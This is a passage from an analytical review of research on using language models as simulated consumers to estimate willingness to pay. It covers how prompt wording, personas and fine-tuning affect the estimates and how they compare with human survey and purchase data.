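Swapping the two rooms in every pair is a clean test of stability, because the choice itself stays the same. The values for club access were fairly stable, changing by 9% to 18%, but the smaller values changed much more. Llama's value for the harbour view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, so GPT-4o replaced Llama as the model closest to the guests. Imprecise estimates explain part of this. GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not statistically distinguishable from zero in the first run, and a few changed answers out of 240 can greatly alter such a small value.

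The logit also includes a constant for the room listed second. Dividing that constant by the price coefficient shows what a room's position was worth, as it does for any other feature. For Llama, being listed first was worth about HK$960 in one run and HK$660 in the other, more than the guests would pay for club access. For Gemini, it was worth about HK$100 to HK$150, while GPT-4o slightly favoured the second room. The smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 3B, always picked the first room, so its answers contain no trade-offs. Reusens and colleagues left it and the other small models out of the main results.

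Averaging over both orders removes a constant position effect, but the effect may change with the prompt. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) finds this in a different task, where models compared items with no objectively better answer. There, small differences between instructions that look essentially identical can strengthen or weaken particular biases.

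Reusens and colleagues also wrote three paraphrases of the room descriptions, one of them little more than a list. Gemini's values hardly moved. GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some turned negative. Pairing the rooms differently produced a similar ranking of the models, with Llama again the least stable. Quoting prices in US dollars mattered less than the researchers had expected, though one Llama run implied a preference for lower floors. Ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 gave values close to those at 0. Gemini was both the newest model and the most stable in these tests, which suggests that better models may have steadier trade-offs, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

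Changes to the descriptions had larger effects. The original prompt said that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When Reusens and colleagues removed this detail, the value Llama placed on club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, and the other models' values also fell by about half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models.

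They reasonably treat these results as evidence that a hotel could manipulate an assistant through its descriptions. The results are weaker evidence of unstable preferences, because the descriptions contained real information. Breakfast is worth money, and some people would pay more for a view with sunsets, though a fourfold increase is harder to justify.

### Past choices and personas

The largest shifts came from information about the user. In some runs, the prompt included three earlier choices in which the user had always taken the dearer or always the cheaper room. In others, it contained the persona of the budget student or of the business traveller, whose company pays and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Researchers also use personas to represent income groups, but these two were meant to be extreme. For club access alone, the results in Hong Kong dollars were:

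| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Three expensive past choices | 6.4 times as much | 8.5 times as much | 10 times as much | – |
| Business traveller | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 | 513 (business guests) |
| Student | -190 | 160 | Always took the cheaper room | 411 (leisure guests) |
| Student with three cheap past choices | 181 | 243 | Always took the cheaper room | 411 (leisure guests) |

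The direction of these shifts mostly makes sense, but their size does not. When a user chose the dearer room, that showed only that its advantages were worth at least the price difference, which was never more than HK$1,600. After three such choices, Llama's answers implied a value of roughly HK$12,000 for club access, which those choices cannot justify. The direction was sometimes wrong too. A single, carefully constructed example of a user choosing the cheaper room raised GPT-4o's values for every feature except the mini bar.

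The comparison with real business and leisure guests is a little unfair to the models, because the personas were practically told to disregard cost or to spend as little as possible, and the guests were not. A person who took those instructions literally might also have always booked the cheaper room for the student. Reusens and colleagues make the fair point against Gemini that even a student on a tight budget might pay slightly more for a booking she can cancel. But Gemini's behaviour in this case was perfectly stable. It followed a simple rule, so there is no trade-off to estimate.

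### Why the dollar values explode

The figure of HK$92,562 for club access is almost 58 times the largest price difference Gemini saw. It owes its size to the division by the price coefficient. Because Reusens and colleagues put all features on a common scale before fitting the logit, their formula for WTP also contains standard deviations. With the minus sign that gives a desirable feature a positive value when the price coefficient is negative, it is

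WTP = −(feature coefficient × σ_price) / (price coefficient × σ_feature)

where σ is the standard deviation of a feature across the rooms, about HK$566 for the price and 0.5 for club access. Without a persona, Gemini's coefficients were 9.94 for club access and -13.25 for price, which gives HK$849. If the coefficient for club access stays at 9.94 and only the price coefficient changes, the result is:

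| Price coefficient | Implied value of club access (HK$) |
|---|---|
| -13.25 | 849 |
| -5 | 2,250 |
| -1 | 11,250 |
| -0.12 | 94,000 |
| -0.01 | 1,125,000 |
| +0.12 | -94,000 |

A price coefficient of about -0.12 would therefore produce the business traveller's figure, even if Gemini's coefficient for the club were no higher than before. Moving the price coefficient from -0.12 to -0.01 would hardly change any choice between two rooms, but it would multiply the WTP by twelve.

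Sampling error makes this problem worse. Suppose the price coefficient is -0.12 with a standard error of 0.10, which are invented but typical figures. The 95% interval then runs from about -0.32 to +0.08. At -0.32, club access is worth HK$35,000. As the coefficient rises toward zero, that value grows without limit, and if the coefficient is just above zero, the value is hugely negative. The data are therefore compatible with almost any large number, and the only safe conclusion is that price barely affected the choices.

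Gemini's price coefficient did become positive when the prompt also gave the business traveller three expensive past choices, and the formula then produced a negative value for every feature. Reusens and colleagues suggest that Gemini associated a higher price with more comfort. This resembles the confounding that Gui and Toubia describe, in which a price affects the model's assumptions about details the prompt leaves out.

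The student persona caused the opposite failure. When price predicts every choice perfectly, the logit has no best estimate, because making the price coefficient more negative always improves the fit. Llama and GPT-4o chose a more expensive room in fewer than 5% of pairs, which was enough to fit the logit, but their estimated values for several features were negative. A researcher would learn more from how often the language model chose the room with club access at each price difference, because that share stays between 0 and 100% however little the price matters.

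### Dividing a choice among the words of the prompt

A WTP estimate assumes that the model is responding to the products. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) proposes a way to measure how far this is true. The paper first appeared in March 2024, but its current version tests much newer models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The weights of all four are public, so Mohammadi could read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated replies.

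In the main example, flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, flight B costs $350 and takes two, and the model answers "A" or "B". Inserting four invisible zero-width spaces raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing it from 92% to 59%. Mohammadi picked these two cases as illustrations, but adding blank lines changed the answer probabilities of Muse Glimmer and both Gemma models at least slightly on all 16 versions of the flight question. Repeating the same question would not reveal this sensitivity, because the probabilities change only when the text changes.

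Changing one detail at a time is not enough to divide a choice among several details, since their effects depend on each other. Mohammadi measures each effect on the log-odds of choosing flight A, ln[P(A) / P(B)]. Raising flight A's price by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 3.25 with the original wording, but by only 2.50 after ten small edits to the wording and layout. The edits alone raised the log-odds by about 0.50. If we treat the ten edits as a single change, the credit depends on which change comes first:

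| Order | Price rise | Edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price rise first | -3.25 | +1.25 | -2.00 |
| Edits first | -2.50 | +0.50 | -2.00 |
| Average | -2.88 | +0.88 | -2.00 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised the rule in 1953 for dividing a jointly produced total among the members of a group. With n separate changes, the Shapley value of change i is

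φ_i = (1 / n!) × sum over all n! orders of (log-odds just after adding i − log-odds just before)

The values always add up to the total effect. Eleven changes can be ordered in almost 40 million ways but form only 2,048 combinations, so Mohammadi could test every combination on the model and calculate the values exactly.

The ten edits included replacing "Flight" with "Option", "costs" with "is priced at" and a comma with a semicolon. For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the edits' combined Shapley values were larger than the value for the $150 price change in half of the 16 versions of the question, ignoring the direction of each effect. For the Gemma models, the price change had the larger value in three quarters of the versions. Each edit alone typically had a much smaller effect than the price change. For Muse Glimmer, the median absolute Shapley value was 1.51 for the price change and at most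 0.33 for any single edit.

A second calculation estimates how much each of the 49 words, values and line breaks in one prompt influenced the answer. It starts with underscores in place of the words, restores the pieces one by one in 1,000 random orders, and averages the effect of each. The two prices and two travel times accounted for only 11% of the influence on Muse Glimmer's answer. The most influential piece was the letter "B" at the end of the instruction. Across the 16 versions, the median share for prices and travel times ranged from 9% for Muse Glimmer to 38% for Gemma 4 31B.

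These shares are weak evidence against the models. They are low partly because there are only four values among the 49 pieces, and those four would account for just 8% if every piece mattered equally. The averages also come mostly from prompts that are fragments full of underscores, in which a lone "$200" can mean little. When Mohammadi removed a single price or travel time from the complete question, the log-odds changed by 1.5 to 2.3, several times that value's average credit. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, all four models chose it every time, with a probability above 90%.

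The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. For Qwen, it was 19% with every word separate, 41% with the words grouped into ten phrases, and 65% with everything except the four values treated as one piece. Mohammadi reports all three figures and asks researchers to state which division they used. The edits are more relevant to stability, because a researcher might have written any of the prompts in that test.

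### Dollar values across equivalent wordings

An appendix to the same paper contains the result that bears most directly on WTP. For each combination of edits, Mohammadi fitted a linear regression of the log-odds on the differences in price and travel time, and divided one coefficient by the other. The paper reports a value only if the price coefficient is negative and at least twice its standard error, a rule that would have screened out many of the explosive hotel estimates. Two further sets of questions, on hotels and smartphones, followed the same design. Across one or two thousand wordings of each question, the values ranged as follows:

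| Feature | Qwen 3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour less in the air | $50–65 | $47–86 | $44–57 | $45–60 |
| A mile closer to the city centre | $15–21 | $11–29 | $15–21 | $13–24 |
| An extra gigabyte of storage | $0.61–0.92 | $0.59–1.64 | $0.52–0.95 | $0.63–1.02 |

For flights, three of the models stay within about 15% of their middle values, which is much steadier than their individual choices would suggest. This is partly because each value is a ratio of regression coefficients. An edit that makes a model lean towards "A" in every question changes the regression's constant but not its coefficients, and an edit that strengthens all the model's reactions equally cancels out in the ratio. Muse Glimmer's results are less stable. Its highest value for a gigabyte is almost three times its lowest, and the rule left the value undefined for 185 of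 the 2,048 smartphone wordings.

However, the design itself may be keeping the values in a narrow range. Each feature had only two levels, and the flights differed by $150 and three hours, which is $50 per hour. Only two of the 16 versions made the model trade one against the other. In the rest, one flight was better or the two were identical. Suppose a respondent always chooses the better flight when there is one, shows no preference between identical flights and has the same confidence in every other choice. The regression then gives a value that depends only on how she resolves the two real trade-offs:

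| When one flight is cheaper and the other faster | Estimated value of an hour |
|---|---|
| Always takes the cheaper flight | $25 |
| Has no preference | $50 |
| Always takes the faster flight | $100 |

Someone who always takes the cheaper flight shows only that an hour is worth less than $50 to her. It could be worth nothing, but the regression would still estimate $25. When Mohammadi described the respondent as a budget-conscious consumer, the estimates for the two Gemma models were $25.33 and $24.83. Both are almost exactly what the first row predicts, so they may not be precise valuations, even though they barely changed with the formatting.

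The other two sets of questions show the same pattern. The built-in ratios were $15 per mile and $0.78 per gigabyte, and each model's median value was within about a third of them. Mohammadi notes that the estimate does not have to be close to the ratio, and that two levels are too few to show how valuations change over a wider range. Doubling the price difference would be a simple test. The dollar figure would stay roughly the same if the model had a real valuation of time, but would double if the model merely treated a better price and a better travel time as equally important.

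### The model, the setting and the wording

Small edits to the prompt may affect the results less than the choice of model does. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open-weight models how likely a described traveller was to choose each of 300 American airports as a destination. Repeated answers from one model soon settled on the same top airports, but these differed between models. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes and 0.13 to 0.33 when the researchers changed the prompt for one model.

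The hotel results partly agree. Without a persona, the value of free cancellation was almost four times as high for Llama as for Gemini. That gap was wider than the one produced by swapping the rooms within either model. But the business persona changed Gemini's value for club access far more than any switch between models did.

The setting described in the prompt can also matter more than the exact wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, the least stable of the three hotel models, compare 15 countries in settings such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Changing the setting shifted the model's preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did. Although the study measured country preferences rather than WTP, it suggests that a model's WTP as a travel assistant may not predict its WTP as a simulated shopper.

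### People respond to framing too

Defenders of simulated respondents can answer that human preferences are not perfectly stable either. People favour the first option on a list to some extent, as Reusens and colleagues point out, and they give extra weight to whatever a question emphasises. Their stated WTP also depends on the method used to measure it, as Schmidt and Bijmolt's review found. If a simulation is supposed to reproduce survey answers, it should reproduce these effects, so a model that never reacted to framing would also be inaccurate.

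This reply doesn't apply to invisible characters, which no person could see. It also works only if the model shows the same framing effects as people. Mohammadi tested this with the word "only", which sellers use to make a price seem small. Writing "costs only $200" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 44% to 53%, as a marketing textbook would predict. But when Mohammadi repeated the test with 1,024 equivalent wordings of the question, the word raised the probability in 347, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248. For both Gemma models, it lowered the probability in nearly all the wordings. A researcher who tried a single wording could have reported a human-like framing effect that most other wordings don't produce.

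Few studies compare models with people directly. A 2024 study of survey questions by Tjuatja and colleagues, which Mohammadi and Huang and colleagues both cite, found that models generally don't show the biases that certain wording changes cause in people, and that they react to other changes that don't affect human answers. Similarly, in the toothpaste surveys by Brand and colleagues, announcing new flavours changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices but not people's. These findings suggest that models are not unstable in the way people are, though the models in both studies are now old.

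Inconsistent answers might also come from several preferences that are each stable. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's contradictory choices may come from a mixture of different rankings rather than from unreliability. This is plausible for a system trained on the writing of many people. The mixture would be useful to a market researcher if it resembled the mix of preferences among real customers, but less so if adding a blank line to the prompt can change which ranking the model uses.

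To separate human-like framing effects from noise, a researcher would need to give people and models the same set of wordings, assign the people to wordings at random, and compare how much WTP changes in each group. Neither the hotel study nor the token-noise study did this. The hotel guests answered a single survey in 2015, and Mohammadi's tests involved no human respondents. A second group of people should also receive the original wording, to show how much two estimates differ by chance.

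A survey of guests could start with club access. If guests who read nothing about breakfast and cocktails valued the club at around HK$220 instead of HK$437, then the halving of Llama's value was a normal reaction to missing information, even though its values were far too high in both cases. If the guests still offered about HK$400, perhaps because everyone knows what a hotel club provides, then Llama was responding to the length of the description. The same survey could include the three paraphrases of the room descriptions. The paraphrases should hardly change the guests' values, so any large shift in a model's values would have to come from the wording.

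## Whether models reproduce the spread of valuations across people

A model could give the correct average valuation under every wording and still mispredict sales. Suppose 90 people would each pay exactly $5 for a product. In another group of 90, ten people would pay $1, ten would pay $2, and so on up to ten who would pay $9. Average WTP is $5 in both groups. If each unit costs the seller $4, the results are:

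| Price | Buyers, everyone at $5 | Profit | Buyers, spread from $1 to $9 | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 90 | $0 | 60 | $0 |
| $5 | 90 | $90 | 50 | $50 |
| $6 | 0 | $0 | 40 | $80 |
| $7 | 0 | $0 | 30 | $90 |
| $8 | 0 | $0 | 20 | $80 |

The best price is $5 for the uniform group and $7 for the varied one. A seller who wrongly believed that everyone in the varied group would pay $5 might order 90 units, sell 50 and lose $110. If each unit cost $6, the seller could not profit from the uniform group but could make $40 from the varied one by charging $8.

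The demand curve for N such buyers is

D(p) = N × [1 − F(p)]

where F(p) is the share of people whose WTP is below p. The slope of this curve is −N × f(p), where f(p) measures how densely people's valuations cluster around that price. If many people have a WTP just above the current price, a small increase drives many of them away. A simulation with too little spread will therefore usually exaggerate price sensitivity near the average valuation, and one with too much spread will understate it.

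Simulated demand curves always contain some spread in WTP, but it may not come from differences between people. In the logit example with utility V = 2 − 0.5 × price, the random term alone spreads WTP around $4 with a standard deviation of about $3.60. Halving the temperature can double all the weights, which reduces the standard deviation to about $1.80. Researchers usually describe different people in the prompt to obtain differences that resemble real ones.

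### Exaggerated differences between income groups

GPT-3.5 Turbo came fairly close to people's average valuations of laptop memory and storage in the 2024 surveys. Brand and colleagues also tested whether it could reproduce the valuations of particular groups. They estimated WTP separately for respondents of different incomes, genders, ages, races, education levels and political parties. They then added a phrase to the prompt, such as one giving the customer's annual income, and repeated the survey for each group. By income, the results were:

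| Annual income | Memory, people (per GB) | Memory, model (per GB) | Declined to buy, people | Declined to buy, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | $17.80 | -$4.40 | 49% | 95% |
| $50,000–74,999 | $26.50 | $2.50 | 50% | 34% |
| $75,000–150,000 | $22.10 | $22.90 | 52% | 19% |
| Over $150,000 | $19.40 | $99.60 | 47% | 34% |

People with low and high incomes valued memory almost equally and declined to buy about equally often. The simulated poor customer, however, bought almost nothing and preferred less memory to more. The simulated rich customer's price coefficient was positive, so the $99.60 estimate for that customer is not a willingness to pay in the ordinary sense.

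The averages don't show any of this. Weighting the four groups by their share of the human respondents gives an average memory value of about $19 for the model and $21 for people, and about half of both the simulated and the human respondents declined to buy. A researcher who saw only these averages would have thought the simulation nearly perfect, though some of the agreement is luck because the $99.60 means little.

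Brand and colleagues found that the model often ranked income groups correctly by how much more they valued a MacBook than a Surface. This premium rose with income from $12.50 to $225.60 among people, and from -$2.60 to $722.50 in the simulation. But the model applied the same ranking to memory and storage, where people's valuations showed no such pattern. It seems to have learned that richer people pay more, but not which features they pay more for.

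In at least one case, the model reversed a difference between racial groups. Black respondents declined to buy 37% of the time and white respondents 54%, but the model declined 65% of the time when the prompt described a Black customer and 21% when it described a white customer.

The human figures for small groups are uncertain, since only about 30 of the roughly 300 respondents were Black and about 40 earned over $150,000. The political results show how much this uncertainty matters. Democrats valued the MacBook $72 more than Republicans did in this survey, which makes the simulated gap of $625 look greatly exaggerated, but the human gap was $410 in the second laptop survey, which had new respondents. The result for memory is more secure, because the second survey again found that people with the lowest and highest incomes valued it almost equally.

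### Flattened differences after fine-tuning

Brand and colleagues also repeated their fine-tuning on the first laptop survey with each respondent's income and gender added to the training prompts. In the second survey, which included the projector, the results were:

| Feature and group | People | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook, men | -$50 | -$74 | $45 |
| MacBook, women | $249 | -$73 | $57 |
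| Memory per GB, under $50,000 | $18.00 | -$2.20 | $20.50 |
| Memory per GB, over $150,000 | $17.00 | $103.90 | $25.10 |
| Projector, under $50,000 | $219 | -$118 | $169 |
| Projector, over $150,000 | $142 | $2,787 | $192 |

Before fine-tuning, the simulated rich customer valued a projector at about twice the price of the most expensive laptop on offer. After fine-tuning, the income groups gave nearly the same answers. Smaller differences between groups were an improvement for memory, where people barely differ, but a serious error for the MacBook, where the $299 gap between men and women shrank to about $12. A firm that relied on the tuned model would have concluded that men would pay extra for a MacBook, although the men in the survey preferred the Surface.

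Some of the flattening was present before fine-tuning. The untuned model gave different valuations for men and women in the first survey ($17 and $114 for the MacBook) but similar ones in the second. The change from exaggerated to flattened differences is much clearer for income than for gender.

The two errors probably have different causes. An untuned model may give too much weight to a personal detail when it is the only one in the prompt, as GPT-4o mini did with the price of Coca-Cola, the rival product. The hotel study's student and business personas had similarly extreme effects. During fine-tuning, a model can greatly reduce its prediction error just by matching the average choice for each pair of laptops. Gender helps predict some of those choices, but it is a single word in a prompt that also describes two products. Brand and colleagues suspect that models learn simple quantities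 such as market shares from small samples more easily than WTP.

They suggest training a separate model for each customer segment. Each model would then learn from the right people, but the group earning over $150,000 would have supplied fewer than 500 answers. Reweighting personas to fit human totals would not solve the problem either. If every simulated customer values the MacBook at between $45 and $68, as the tuned groups did, no mixture of them can represent men who would pay $50 to avoid it.

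### Asking for words instead of ratings

Models' answers can also vary too little because of how researchers collect them. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash act as consumers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product. The models nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the rest for PyMC Labs.

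They argue that the models have more varied opinions than these ratings suggest and that asking for a number suppresses the variety. Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, lets the model reply in a sentence or two and converts the reply into ratings:

1. The prompt describes a consumer, shows the product concept and asks how likely the consumer is to buy it.
2. A separate program turns the reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating.
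3. The researchers calculate how similar the reply is to each statement and convert the similarities into probabilities.

The conversion subtracts the lowest similarity, s_min, from each of the five and rescales the results to add up to one:

P(r) = (s_r − s_min) / [sum of (s − s_min) over all five ratings]

For example, the reply "I'd probably buy it" might have similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58 to the statements for ratings 1 to 5. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, which gives probabilities of 0, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%. Maier and colleagues average these probabilities over six sets of reference statements and then over all simulated consumers.

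Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys of personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. To measure how well it reproduced the products' popularity, they correlated the models' average ratings with people's across the 57 products. Even two groups of people would not agree perfectly, so they also split each survey's respondents at random into halves and correlated the halves, repeating this 2,000 times. The correlation between GPT-4o and people was 90% of the correlation between the halves. They describe this as 90% of human test–retest reliability, although no one answered the survey twice.

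The distributions of ratings also became much closer to people's. GPT-4o's similarity score rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88, where 1 means the distributions are identical. The researchers had adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may work less well on new ones.

This is good evidence that asking for numbers caused much of the narrowness, but not that the simulated consumers differ from one another as people do. In the example above, a single reply produces four different ratings, so the panel would appear to hold a range of opinions even if every simulated consumer gave that same reply.

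The researchers' own test supports this doubt. When they removed the consumer's age, income and other characteristics from the Gemini prompts, the similarity between the distributions of model and human ratings rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but the correlation with people's product preferences fell from 92% to 50% of its ceiling. Without a persona, Gemini rated almost everything favourably. People did too, with average ratings close to 4 for all the products, so a simulation could match the distribution but give the company little help in choosing which product to launch.

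With demographic details included, the models reproduced some differences between groups. Simulated consumers with budget problems were less likely to buy, as in the human surveys, and GPT-4o reproduced the lower purchase intent of both younger and older people. Both models were less accurate on differences by gender and region, though these had little effect on people's answers.

Even perfect purchase-intent ratings would not provide a demand curve. Two shoppers who would definitely buy a toothpaste at $4 would both answer 5, even if one had a WTP of $4.10 and the other $12. Each survey covered one product concept, so the data do not show how the ratings of any product change with its price. Comparing cheap products with expensive ones would not isolate the effect of price, since they also differ in quality and brand. A researcher could ask for ratings of the same product at several prices,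 but would still need a rule for turning a rating of 4 into a probability of purchase.

### Answers that belong to the same person

Some pricing decisions depend on how people's answers to different questions are correlated. Suppose half of a population buys small treats four times a month and the other half never does. Suppose also that half would pay 300 yuan for a treat and the other half at most 40. Average demand at 300 yuan is two purchases per person per month if the frequent buyers are the people who would pay 300, but zero if the people who would pay 300 never buy treats. A simulation could match the distribution of answers to each question exactly without showing which case is true.

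In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) try to simulate complete respondents by training two language models on human surveys. The first learns how often people choose each answer. The second learns from whole questionnaires to predict each answer from the respondent's earlier ones, and then generates 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person. The researchers reweight these questionnaires so that the share choosing each answer matches the first model's predictions, which leaves the combination of answers within each questionnaire unchanged.

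In one test with Qwen3.5-9B on the European Social Survey, this method matched the answers to single questions about as well as a model trained on each question separately. It was much better at matching Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, with an average error of 0.08 compared with the other model's 0.36.

Huang and colleagues also applied the method to pricing, using 488 responses to a survey about small treats. Respondents reported how often they bought treats and the price range of their latest purchase. The researchers treated that range as the most each person would spend. For a given price, they counted the monthly purchases of everyone whose maximum was at least that high.

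A language model with no training on the survey predicted that people would make an average of 1.197 purchases a month at 300 yuan. The average in the records of 97 people held out for testing was 0.317. A shop that stocked to match the prediction would have about 880 units left over each month for every 1,000 customers. If each unit cost 150 yuan and the leftovers were worthless, the shop would lose about 84,000 yuan overall.

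This shows how expensive an unrealistic simulation can be, but not that incoherent answers caused the error. The untrained model may have exaggerated how often people buy or how much they spend. Coherent respondents gave the highest estimated profit, but a simpler method that also used a respondent's earlier answers came too close to distinguish the difference from chance. The price of someone's latest purchase is also a poor measure of WTP, since a person who spent 40 yuan last time might have been willing to spend 100.

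### A digital twin for each respondent

If a persona with one or two details leads to stereotypes, a much fuller description might work better. The dataset that Tigre and Souto later tested comes from *Twin-2K-500*, for which Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for an average of 2.4 hours each about their personality, finances, reasoning and much else. They then put each person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1-mini and asked this "digital twin" questions whose answers they had left out of the prompt.

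These included the 40 purchase decisions from Gui and Toubia's pricing experiment. People answered the purchase questions twice, about two weeks apart and at the same prices, so the twins' accuracy could be compared with people's consistency. Across all 17 tasks in the study, only one of which concerned prices, the twins were 71.7% accurate. Random answers would have been 59.2% accurate, and people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones with 81.7% accuracy. Toubia and colleagues emphasise that the twins' accuracy was 88% of the human figure, but the twins' improvement over random answers was only 56% as large as people's.

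Twins did much worse on prices alone in a later test. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, took 30 of the respondents and 20 of the products, and scored the twins against both rounds of human answers:

| Predictor of purchase decisions | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano with all the person's other answers | 57.3% | 55.8% |
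| gpt-5.4 with all the person's other answers | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| gpt-5.4-nano with seven selected answers and a rule for using them | 62.3% | 62.6% |

People gave the same answer in both rounds 85.0% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, 57% accuracy is barely better than a coin toss, and it may be no better than a prediction that ignores who is answering. For example, if people refused 60% of the products, a program that always answered no would be right 60% of the time.

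The best result came from seven answers about self-control in spending and the wish to own distinctive brands. The long transcript apparently contained useful information that the model failed to pick out, but even the selected answers added little. Deng and colleagues also fitted simple statistical models to human choices, including one that used the same seven answers and details of the product. Shuffling the answers among respondents did not change any of that model's yes-or-no predictions, so they depended entirely on the product details.

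Tigre and Souto report much higher agreement, 83.9%, between people and their GPT-4.1-mini twins on the same pricing task. They also found about equally good agreement across age, income and gender groups, a more favourable result than their general caution about subgroups suggests. The studies used different models and samples, but it is not clear why these differences would produce a gap of more than 20 percentage points. The higher figure would mean that the twins predicted people almost as well as people predicted themselves, which would be surprising given the average of 71.7% over all tasks. It would be unwise to rely on it until someone explains the gap.

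The aggregate results were better. The twins' average demand curve fell as the price rose, except at a price of zero, where their responses were unrealistic. It was also generally closer to the human curve than the curves Gui and Toubia had obtained without personal data. The twins used a different model as well as more information, so the personal data may not explain all of the improvement.

Twins can reproduce a demand curve well even if they predict individual decisions poorly. In Deng and colleagues' sample, people changed about 15% of their purchase decisions between the two rounds, but the full sample's average demand curves were practically identical, so changes in opposite directions must have nearly cancelled out. Twins' errors can cancel in the same way. If 40% of people and 40% of twins buy a product, but which twins buy is random, the total is exactly right and only 52% of the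 individual predictions are correct.

This may not matter to a shop that charges everyone the same price. But based on Deng and colleagues' figures, a firm that used the twins to target discounts at price-sensitive customers would send many of the discounts to the wrong people.

Some of the other tasks suggest that detailed personal histories do not guarantee varied answers. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of the twins refused it. People were divided in a choice between lotteries, but every twin chose the safer one. The twins' answers may vary more in purchase decisions, which these tasks did not test. But errors of this kind could make the demand curve too steep for some products while other errors make it too flat for others, and an average over 40 products would hide both. A better test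 would offer each twin every product at every price, record the highest price it accepts for each product, and compare the spread of those prices with the human demand curve for that product.

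## Whether the right benchmark is survey answers or real purchases

The human demand curves for those 40 products come from 991 respondents who passed Gui and Toubia's attention checks, none of whom had to pay for the products they said they would buy. Most comparisons between models and people use survey answers of this kind, including the laptop and tablet studies by Brand and colleagues. A match shows that a model answers surveys as people do. How well the model predicts sales also depends on how closely people's answers follow their purchases, which these studies do not test.

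A survey is still a sensible benchmark for some purposes. Researchers can ask people and the model the same question and assign the prices at random, which is rarely possible with sales data. A firm that only wants a cheaper version of its usual survey may not need to compare the model with real purchases.

A firm setting a price needs to know what people will actually pay, and testing a model against survey answers can make an accurate model look inaccurate. Suppose people would pay $10 for a product but say they would pay $12.10, an overstatement of 21%, which is the average that Schmidt and Bijmolt found. A model that answered $10 would be exactly right about purchases but 17% below the survey answer.

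### Comments, purchases and survey answers

Horton has suggested that the text models train on is closer to revealed than to stated preference. The idea has some appeal, since people give survey answers only because a researcher asked, but when they write about shopping they often describe something they did with their own money, such as returning a laptop or switching to a cheaper brand.

Online comments differ from both sales records and survey answers. A shop's till records every purchase and its price, including purchases by people who would never write about what they bought. Comments come only from people with a reason to write, such as to complain or to boast about a bargain. The biggest gap is probably the people who saw a price and decided not to buy, because estimating a demand curve requires counting them and most of them write nothing.

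If Horton were right, we might expect models' valuations to be somewhat below those in hypothetical surveys, and closer to what people pay in experiments with real money. GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors don't fit this pattern. Its valuations were below the human ones for laptop memory and about three times too high for fluoride. But errors that large could easily hide a modest difference between stated and revealed preference, so Horton could still be right. A better test would ask a model and two groups of people the same questions, and require only one of the groups to pay.

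### A survey checked against the market

The human figure in the 2023 fluoride comparison is better than most survey figures. It comes from Fong, Guo and Rao (2022), who tested whether correcting false claims about aluminium, fluoride and genetically modified ingredients changes what people will pay. The American Marketing Association's *How debunking consumers misbeliefs shapes their spending* (2024) describes their conjoint experiments as incentive-compatible. Respondents in such experiments do best by choosing honestly, usually because the researchers may carry out one of their choices for real.

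According to slides by Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024), Fong and colleagues checked prices as well as market shares against real-world data.

Market shares alone would be a weak check on price sensitivity, since the original and doubled weights in the earlier logit example gave the same share at $4 but different elasticities. Prices can be more informative, because a seller's most profitable price depends on how many customers leave as the price rises. A survey that passes both checks is a reasonable benchmark for the value of fluoride, but the checks do not replace an experiment that changes prices and counts sales.

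### 389,890 random prices

Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, analysed such an experiment at a grocery chain in the American Midwest. Over 35 weeks from July 2019, a pricing company set 389,890 random prices for 409 products, including cheese, pasta, candy and facial tissues, in 82 stores. Each product's first random price was between 2% and 20% above or below its old price, and later prices moved up or down from there. Another 34 stores in a different area kept their ordinary prices.

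For each product, Bray and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(sales + 0.1) = α + η × ln(price) + error

where η is the own-price elasticity. They added 0.1 because many products sold nothing on some days and the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the test stores, they used only the random part of each price. The average elasticities, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic, were:

| Period | Control stores | Test stores |
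|---|---|---|
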